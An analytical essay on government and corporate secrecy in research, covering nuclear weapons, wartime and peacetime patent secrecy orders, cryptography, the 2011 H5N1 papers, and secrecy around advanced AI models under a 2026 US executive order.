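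The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to build an atomic bomb than the United States had, which suggests that written knowledge was not enough. The United States took about three years from the Army's takeover of the project in 1942 to its first test. The Soviet Union took four years from August 1945, even with stolen documents, and Britain took almost six from its decision in January 1947, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The comparison is rough, because the United States had more money and its factories had not been bombed. Still, knowing from the start that a bomb was possible did not make up for the other two countries' disadvantages.

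MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from this that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would be "uninvented" in a limited sense. A later generation would have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the work. The difficulty of remaking Fogbank, the lost warhead material, was a small example.

A country also needs industry and money to build a nuclear weapon. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, lists some of what is required: enriched uranium or plutonium, chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A spy's photographs could supply very little of this. Libya bought centrifuge equipment and weapon-design documents from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan,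 a Pakistani engineer, but had made little progress when it abandoned its programme in 2003.

The importance of tacit knowledge can be used to argue against secrecy or for it. Officials may be guarding documents far more carefully than necessary, since a thief would still lack the skill to use them. Or secrecy may work well, but mainly by keeping people apart, because an engineer who can't visit a laboratory or hire its staff has to learn by trial and error what a colleague could have shown him in a week.

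The history of the gas centrifuge supports both views. Inference describes how the Soviet Union captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, and put him to work on centrifuges in 1946, though he had never seen one. Despite American secrecy, he used an antiquated model and some outdated literature to develop a design far more efficient than the one the Americans had tried during the war. The Soviet Union then lost control of the technology by releasing him in 1956. He attended a conference in the Netherlands, saw that his design was better than anything on display, and joined the industry there, and Iran's centrifuges descend from his.

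Khan's own career shows that documents can still matter. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which later built a bomb. He had worked in the centrifuge industry, and Pakistan gave him money and years to make the designs work. Secret documents are probably most valuable to a country in that position, which has the skill to use the designs but not to develop its own.

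Restricting contact between people also harms a country's own research, because its scientists learn from one another in the same way. It can even hide that a rival is ahead. Jeremy Bernstein, the physicist who wrote the *Inference* review, was at Los Alamos in 1957, when its research on controlled fusion was still secret. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened their work the following year, and Bernstein recalls that the Russians had more to teach the Americans than to learn from them.

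### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best measurements of how much secrecy harms research come from patents. During the Second World War the US Patent Office put about 11,200 applications, roughly one in twenty-five, under secrecy orders. The orders covered radar, synthetic rubber and much else. The inventor could not sell or describe the invention, could not appeal, and risked two years in prison for disclosing it. Any one of four reviewing agencies could impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it.

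In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found about 8,500 of these applications in the agencies' files. The Patent Office had granted 6,353 of them by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most stayed secret after the war, so his results don't directly cover nuclear research.

He could not simply compare secret patents with open ones, because officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret, and the comparison would have made secrecy seem to help invention. The secret patents eventually received about two and a half more citations in later patents than others of the same type and year, while patents overall averaged 4.6.

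Gross instead used the fact that the Patent Office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on one day, 30 November 1945. By then an application from 1940 could have been secret for years, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. He compared the secret patents from each year with open patents of the same type and year, including some that officials had considered making secret but decided against. If long secrecy discouraged later inventors, the secret patents from 1940 should have done worse relative to their open counterparts than those from 1945.

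Secrecy orders reduced follow-on work for inventors without government research contracts. Secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any later citation than patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, while those from 1945 were about 6 points more likely. The missing citations were mainly ones inventors would have made three or four years after the original application. Later inventors caught up, so Gross thinks the country lost a generation of follow-on work but did not lose the inventions permanently.

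Gross found no such effect for government contractors, or for all inventors combined. He has a good reason for separating the groups, since contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers and so suffered less from the orders. But because the effect appears only after dividing the sample, it deserves more caution than one found in the full sample.

Firms also moved away from fields in which officials had made their wartime patent applications secret. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of its applications made secret in a field, a firm was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the five years after the war. The effect was almost as large in the late 1950s. It was much stronger for firms with fewer than twenty patents before the war, and Gross could not detect it among large firms or government contractors.

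Some products reached the market late or not at all. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for chemical terms first used in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders were ending. But press censorship and ordinary classification may have kept those words out, and a word's absence from American books doesn't prove that German intelligence didn't know about the invention.

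Gross admits that a firm that stopped patenting may have carried on inventing and kept the results to itself. He thinks this is unlikely to explain the pattern, because large firms, which are better placed to rely on trade secrets, reacted less. Patents did not list citations until 1947, so he also misses the earliest follow-on work. He could not measure the effect on the country as a whole, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

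### Secrecy orders in peacetime

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. They identified 2,542 patents with applications from 1982 to 2000 that had been under an order which officials later lifted. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so counting its citations during that time would be useless. The researchers looked instead at the older patents on which each secret invention had built.

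Suppose two antenna patents from 1980 have received the same number of citations by 1986. That year one inventor improves on the first antenna and another improves on the second, but officials make only the first improvement secret. If other inventors learn from such improvements, they should build less on the first antenna than on the second from then on, because they can't see the improvement made to it.

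The main comparison was between 505 older patents whose improvements officials had kept secret for more than three years and 1,244 whose improvements had stayed open. The researchers matched the two groups by technology, year, whether the owner was American, and the number of citations before the order. While the orders lasted, the patents with secret improvements received about 1.35 fewer citations than those with open ones. The study reports this as a drop of about 40 per cent, measured against the average for both groups. Measured against the open group alone, the drop is 36 per cent, and another statistical model in the study gives 29 per cent. The gap did not close in the five years after publication.

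Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year provided a useful check. American patents at the time stayed unpublished until the Patent Office granted them, usually after about two years, so these short orders should have made no difference, and the researchers found none. They also found fewer follow-on inventions when they compared the wording of patents instead of counting citations, and fewer from companies that did no research for the Defense Department.

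Distance mattered as well. Citations by inventors within 500 kilometres of the older patent's owner showed no clear decline, while those from more than 1,000 kilometres away fell by about a third. People nearby probably hear about new work from colleagues or former employees, and people far away have to read about it. Documents therefore seem to matter a good deal for ordinary inventions, which limits how far MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about nuclear weapons extends to other technology.

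Officials do not choose inventions for secrecy orders at random, and matching cannot remove differences that the researchers did not observe. The researchers could not tell how much of the loss came from withholding the patent itself and how much from silencing the inventor. They also studied only orders that officials had lifted, so the thousands still in force may have different effects.

A later reform supports the same conclusion. From late 2000 the United States published most patent applications after eighteen months, rather than only once it granted the patent. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change because they feared it would discourage invention. According to CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, patenting and research spending rose. But the reform left inventors free to claim their patent rights, which a secrecy order suspends, so it is better evidence about the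 value of publication than about the harm done by secrecy orders.

### What the estimates leave out

Neither study measures any harm that secrecy prevented. A 40 per cent loss of follow-on work might be acceptable for hiding a way to jam enemy radar but far too high for hiding a new ceramic. The peacetime sample included both kinds of invention, and its largest category was "stock material or miscellaneous articles", just ahead of radar.

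The losses are also indirect evidence that secrecy works. If American inventors a thousand kilometres away build less on an idea because they can't read about it, foreign engineers who can't read about it probably do too. The peacetime study counted only citations in American patents, however, and a foreign government may learn about the idea through spies. But it would be inconsistent to accept that withholding documents harms American research and claim that it has no effect on anyone else.

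Citation counts may overstate the loss to society, because an inventor who never saw the secret antenna may have invented something equally useful. They may also understate it, because some inventors may never apply for a patent that officials could make secret. When the Patent Office asked in 2012 about extending secrecy orders to inventions of economic importance, lawyers' and industry groups warned that companies would do less research or avoid American patents. The studies also leave out secret research that never produces a patent application.

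These gaps leave plenty of room for argument about what to keep secret. Wellerstein has remarked that critics of secrecy usually accept some secrets and trust only themselves to choose them. Bernstein, who is no great believer in nuclear secrecy, illustrates this in *Inference*. He thinks the information needed for a nuclear weapon has long been in circulation, yet he writes that the physicist Freeman Dyson "really should have known better" than to help a Princeton undergraduate who was trying to design a bomb in the 1970s. Bernstein can reasonably hold both views, since information can be available to a determined government without being easy for everyone to find, but a security officer could use the same reasoning to justify withholding a document.

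Nobody can say whether secrecy has done more good than harm overall. Secrecy about nuclear weapons probably delayed capable states by a few years at most. It may have held back weaker states for longer, but controls on uranium and plutonium were probably the greater obstacle. The harm to civilian research is better measured, and it looks substantial in the fields affected by secrecy orders.

The evidence supports keeping secrets mainly when they are specific facts that have few civilian uses and that rivals are unlikely to discover soon. The case for keeping even those weakens with time. A secret loses value to the government as rivals discover it for themselves, but it continues to hinder researchers at home until somebody lifts the order.

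## How cryptography and the life sciences drew the line

Secrecy suited cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, for most of its history, because governments did nearly all the serious work and few civilians needed it. That changed in the 1970s, when banks and other businesses wanted to protect the valuable data they were sending between computers, and university researchers took up the subject. American officials tried several ways to control the research, but most of it stayed open. Biologists went through a similar dispute over influenza research in 2011, which also ended in publication.

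### Codes outside the government

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by sending it with a courier. Diffie and Hellman suggested that each person have two keys, a published one that anyone could use to encode messages to that person and a secret one needed to decode them.

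The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, of MIT, found a practical way to do this with prime numbers. In a toy version, a woman multiplies the primes 2 and 11, publishes the product, 22, together with the number 3, and keeps the number 7 secret. A friend who wants to send her the number 5 multiplies three 5s together to get 125, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 15. She multiplies seven 15s together, divides by 22 and gets a remainder of 5. An eavesdropper who works out that 22 is 2 times 11 can calculate her secret 7. But nobody has published a practical way for existing computers to recover primes hundreds of digits long from their product.

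This research worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982), a consultant to the National Academies, lists the agency's reasons in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers the NSA could not break, or learn from published work that their own were weak. Published work might also help them attack American codes, a serious risk because coding machines stay in service for decades. Some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing new equipment to last until 2030.

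Secrecy about codes could also make the country less safe. Mitchel Wallerstein pointed out that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with business data, and that companies needed strong encryption to stop them.

### From secrecy orders to voluntary review

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting papers at its upcoming symposium on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. He worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would defend any legal case. The government did nothing. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that it had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

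Patent law gave officials a firmer legal basis for secrecy. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that its professor George Davida had invented. Six months later the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order and told Davida that he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how the device worked. The office gave no reasons or end date, and no indication that he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who planned to sell a cheap voice scrambler also received a secrecy order. After protests and wide press coverage, officials withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

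Thousands of other secrecy orders stayed in force during those years. Davida had the support of a university, and the engineers had a product that ordinary customers might want. Most inventors under secrecy orders probably had less help and attracted less attention.

The government had more influence over research it paid for. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research in American universities, agreed to show cryptography proposals to the NSA, but would not accept objections without reasons. In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest because he thought publishing their likely results would seriously harm national security. He suggested both men talk to the NSA about funding instead.

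The NSF funded them anyway. It told Adleman that it expected basic research to need classification only "in very rare instances", but required him to report any results that might need it and withhold them for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT objected to these terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording. It considered the terms unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography research to the NSA when it asked other experts for comments.

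The NSA also wanted to review research the government had not paid for. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up a nine-member group to look for a compromise. The members were mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, but they included the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered compulsory review, which the NSA supported, but rejected it, partly because it had not sought security clearances for its members and so could not tell how much secrecy the country needed.

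They recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA's director. Nobody would have to take part or follow the advice. Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought that basic research was hard to separate from practical knowledge, and that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one.

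By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with their authors. But it feared that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before it could react. This is a weakness of voluntary review, because an author with a major discovery has the strongest reasons to publish at once. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law article, later concluded that the system had failed and called for legislation.

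### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By early 1982 Inman had moved to the CIA and was warning scientists more generally that the government might impose restraints if they did not restrain themselves. That January he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers' desire to publish and the government's need to protect information were both "powerful forces". Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, quotes the speech in *What price security*. Soon after the speech, Corson led a National Academies study of the problem for the Defense Department and the NSF.

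His panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology but that very little of it had come from universities or open scientific communication. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel recommended leaving university research entirely unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all of four conditions:

- It is developing quickly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
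- It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military advantage from it in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that has it guards it equally well.

The last condition alone rules out controls on most basic science, since foreign universities work on the same problems. For the few projects that met all four conditions but did not merit classification, the panel would let an agency review papers for sixty days and request changes, but not require them. It would also let the government bar citizens of certain countries from working on those projects.

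The panel doubted that other fields could copy the voluntary system for cryptography. Mitchel Wallerstein explained that only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, most of them colleagues, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. One expert agency could judge these papers, and few caused problems. No agency could do the same for all of physics or biology. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning protecting the country by staying ahead.

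President Reagan adopted much of this thinking in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, usually called NSDD-189. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. When such research is federally funded, the government can restrict its results on national security grounds only by classifying them. If the research is not classified, officials may not restrict how scientists carry it out or report it. Agencies must consider whether the work should be classified before awarding a grant, and review their grants periodically afterwards.

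This reverses the born secret doctrine, under which officials had to act before anyone could publish. Scientists had "fought hard" for the policy, according to *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* in *Physics Today*. But the directive made an exception for restrictions in existing laws, including export controls and the Atomic Energy Act. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole.

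### Secret experts and open ones

Officials could argue that their own experts were the best judges of sensitive research because they knew things outsiders did not. In cryptography this was sometimes true. In 1997 the British government revealed that three employees of GCHQ, its codebreaking agency, had discovered public-key methods before the Americans. James Ellis showed in 1970 that such a system was possible. Clifford Cocks found essentially the MIT method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon worked out the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976.

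GCHQ made little use of these discoveries, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. Its staff also seem to have missed the digital signature, which uses the same mathematics to prove who sent a message and later became important to online commerce. Secrecy kept the methods from the public for only a few years. But this case may make secrecy look weaker than it is, because the public would still not know about any GCHQ discovery that nobody outside has repeated.

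Outsiders found a flaw in the American government's Clipper chip that official experts had missed. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls with a classified cipher. The government would hold keys that let police with a warrant listen. Each call began with a block of data containing an encrypted copy of the call's key. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a test, which was meant to stop people from removing the key or faking the block.

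In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the test was too weak. It relied on a sixteen-digit binary number, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. That would take about as many attempts on average, or less than an hour on the equipment Blaze tested. The call would then go through encrypted, but the police would find no usable key.

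Five outside cryptographers had already examined the secret cipher for the government and found no serious weakness. Their judgment held up well when the NSA published the cipher in 1998. The flaw was in the system around the cipher, and Blaze found it because the NSA had let him test a device. Clipper would probably have failed anyway, since few customers wanted a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt.

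### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, both partly funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), submitted papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could come to spread more easily between mammals. The virus rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his paper to *Nature*, a British journal, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to *Science*, an American one.

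The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review the papers. The board decided unanimously that the risks of full publication exceeded the benefits. For the first time, it recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

The board could only advise, and the health department, which passed on the advice, had no authority over journals. Gottron and Shea (2013), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, note that the department had failed once before to dissuade a journal from printing a paper. The editors were willing to consider cutting material from the papers, but only if public health workers and flu researchers could still get the full results, according to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's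 *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

No system existed for doing this. John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, had told the board about five years earlier that the government would need a way to send such information to approved users. When reporters raised the question again, Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that working out the distribution was "not our job", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

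In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, to discuss the papers. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their report. Nobody had settled who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, or how to keep the details confidential once laboratories around the world had them. Some participants also doubted that removing details from the papers would hide much from specialists. The group concluded that a restricted version was not workable in the time available and preferred full publication, after a safety review and a campaign to explain the research to the public.

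The details would have been hard to keep confidential. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 200 laboratories needed them and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them. The chance that none would leak them is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. With five laboratories, it would be about 95 per cent.

Restricting the papers could also have damaged a 2011 international agreement on influenza, under which countries would share virus samples in return for some of the benefits of research. Gottron and Shea explain that countries supplying samples might become less willing to do so if the United States withheld results.

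The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised papers. It recommended publishing both in full, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six, subject to further scientific review and revision. The majority thought the new versions would not readily enable misuse in the near term, and that the results could help officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus. They also worried that withholding the results would harm international cooperation, though they still thought both papers could be misused.

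The board did not rank its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. When members asked about a system for restricted access, officials said they had not found one. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that officials "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to send the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job.

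Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member, complained in a letter that the board could no longer vote for restricted access and had to choose between full publication and none. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota research centre that Osterholm directs, reported in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) that he also accused federal officials of planning the meeting to produce a reversal. NIH rejected the charge. The loss of the restricted-access option seems enough to explain much of the change, whether or not anyone slanted the agenda.

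NIH endorsed publication on 20 April, but the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Restricted access and restricted funding

*Science* took part in a more successful attempt at restricted access in October 2025. It published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), by a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The paper describes a weakness in the software that companies use to check synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and a fix that greatly reduced it. The sensitive data went instead to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit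 organisation in Geneva that reviews each applicant's identity and purpose before granting access.

This plan had advantages over the 2012 plan. An organisation had agreed to run it, and Microsoft helped pay for it. Far fewer people needed the data, mainly those who build or test screening software, and other readers could understand the result without it. But the plan is too new for anyone to know whether it will prevent leaks or treat applicants fairly. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to a private organisation in Geneva, so outsiders may find its decisions harder to examine than a government agency's.

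American policy on risky pathogen research has concentrated on which experiments the government will fund. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes rules that the health department adopted in 2013 for some H5N1 research. To get funding, researchers had to show that the question mattered for public health, that no safer method could answer it, and that they expected to share the results widely.

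Officials paused some of this funding in 2014 and revised the rules several times, most recently in July 2026. The latest policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could seriously harm society. Borderline projects can still receive funding after a review that includes independent outsiders, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Institutions that break the rules may lose federal support for up to five years. Agencies had up to 120 days to issue detailed guidance.

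Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He has long criticised such research and welcomes the change. Banning an experiment avoids the problem of distributing a censored paper, but it also means nobody learns the result, including officials who might have used it to prepare for a pandemic.

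### Why controls stayed narrow, and whether they were too narrow

The main limits on secrecy in cryptography came from capable researchers outside the government and from companies that wanted their work. Officials might have silenced a few engineers in Seattle, but they could hardly suppress a subject that professors at Stanford and MIT were already publishing on. NSDD-189 cannot explain this outcome, because it came seven years after officials withdrew the secrecy orders.

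The directive mattered more in the influenza dispute. It left officials few options between open publication and classification, and classification would have kept the results from many of the people who needed them. Companies influenced the outcome less than did the foreign health officials who wanted the research and the countries that supplied the viruses. The lack of a middle category favoured openness in 2012, but it could lead officials to classify a result that frightened them more.

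Some critics think both fields stayed too open. Strong public encryption protects criminals and foreign governments as well as banks, and the public cannot know what intelligence the NSA lost because of it. In 2005, the biosecurity board approved full publication of research on the 1918 influenza virus. Keim later wished it had taken more time, and told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, that he had some regrets. Gottron and Shea add that advances in biology have made experiments easier to repeat, which raises doubts about whether classification is still the right test for withholding results.

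The objection to open publication is stronger for biology than for cryptography. When researchers publish a flaw in a cipher, engineers can replace the cipher, and everyone who uses it benefits. Nobody can take back a virus once it has started a pandemic. The success of open cryptography is therefore weak evidence that biologists should publish everything.

Nobody is known to have misused the two influenza papers since 2012, but this does not settle the question either. Even if the papers had created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one for the next fourteen years would have been about 99 per cent.

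## How secrecy around advanced AI has grown

Officials who wanted to control research on ciphers or influenza had to deal with university scientists who expected to publish. Most leading AI research now happens at companies, which can stop publishing without anyone's permission. These companies have withheld more since 2019, and in 2026 the US government began keeping important secrets of its own about their models.

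### From open papers to closed models

An AI company can withhold its scientific methods, its training data, or its model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A company can also publish all three, as many university researchers do.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that encouraged its staff to publish. In February 2019 it described GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose, but released the weights of only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages and, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, released the largest in November. Two young researchers had already published their own copy in August, which they could make because OpenAI had explained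 its method.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the method secret too. The technical report, about a hundred pages long, gave many test results but left out the model's size, the computing power, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the bigger reason, though he expected that to change.

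Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, in 2017. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford-led team of researchers, is a rough measure of how companies' openness has changed. It scores them out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their main models, how the models work and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

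Some of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers added companies that disclose little and rewrote many of the questions, so the 2025 average of 40 is not quite comparable with the 2024 average. But the added companies cannot account for all of the fall, because Meta, which the researchers had scored before, fell from 60 to 31. The 2024 average may also have been unusually high, because the researchers had asked companies to supply previously unpublished information. The scores are good evidence that most companies disclose less than half of what the researchers look for, but weaker evidence that disclosure is steadily declining.

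### Commercial, safety and security reasons

A company may want to keep information from competitors, from customers who would misuse it, or from thieves. These reasons overlap, but they justify withholding different things.

Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power and how people used their models after release, according to the 2025 index. Commercial motives explain this better than safety does. A rival or an author considering a copyright lawsuit could learn a lot from a list of training data, but it is hard to see how a terrorist would benefit from knowing how many people use a chatbot.

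Safety was a more convincing reason for Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Anthropic at first gave it only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for vulnerabilities, and released a public version with extra safeguards in June 2026. The delay let defenders repair particular flaws before attackers had the same tool, whereas the staged release of GPT-2 had mainly given people time to prepare.

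Another worry is theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of an enormous investment and can remove its safeguards. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its security for fear of foreign spies. Staff working on one new model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who were also on the project. OpenAI adopted this compartmentalization without any government requirement.

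Companies often give several reasons for secrecy. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor that reasoning. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much each reason counted, and a company that mainly wants to hinder its rivals still has an incentive to mention safety.

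### The executive order of June 2026

The US government's secrecy about AI models grew out of worries about hacking. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June 2026, after calling off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency sixty days to do two things. They had to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or assist cyber operations. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which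 a company could:

- ask the government whether a model it was developing was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who would get the model early and use it to protect important systems.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, who may get it some time before the public does. Press accounts usually describe them simply as coming before the model's release. The order also rules out any compulsory licence for new models.

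The order required officials to classify only the measuring process. It did not require them to keep the framework secret or to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went over the finished framework with selected companies, and three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to release it to anyone else.

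A developer that was not invited therefore cannot tell whether its next model will be covered. It can ask, but officials will compare the model with a threshold that the developer may not be allowed to see. Small companies may seldom have to worry about this, because the vetting would apply only to the most advanced American models, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor.

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place, CBS News reports. The public therefore learns who has taken part only if somebody volunteers the information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did so in September, when he said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

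### The June directive against Anthropic

The framework is voluntary, but a dispute in June probably gave companies a strong reason to cooperate. According to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the government used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Officials cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. The concern later turned out to involve a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

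The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide. Anthropic and the government negotiated in private for the next eighteen days. On 26 June Anthropic restored one of the models, Mythos 5, to an agreed set of trusted partners, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls completely. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after talking to the administration.

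Schiff accepts in his letter that officials may have been responding to a real danger. But customers who lost a product they relied on could not judge whether the danger justified the disruption, and other companies could not learn from the case what to avoid.

### The request and the refusal

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. Protect Democracy (2026) asked officials for an itemised index justifying anything they withheld, which courts have required since the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*.

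Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) names four defendants: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

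The science office responded within two weeks by releasing 132 pages. The AI researcher Gary Marcus obtained a copy and found the pages almost entirely blacked out. They showed little except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies could join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for AI companies. On 30 October the cyber director's office replied for all four defendants that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release no part of them. Protect Democracy posted the letter and index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*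 (2026) describes what they contain.

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | Classified; protected by another law; internal deliberation or advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation or advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | Classified; protected by another law; confidential business information |

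The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to release the information despite the September agreement. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

The claim that the framework is classified is surprising, because in early August Constantin described the benchmarks and thresholds as classified but the framework as merely unpublished. She may have been wrong, or officials may have classified it later. Under the presidential order on classification, they can classify a document even after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official directs it. If the framework was already classified in August, the company staff who went over it with the White House should have held clearances.

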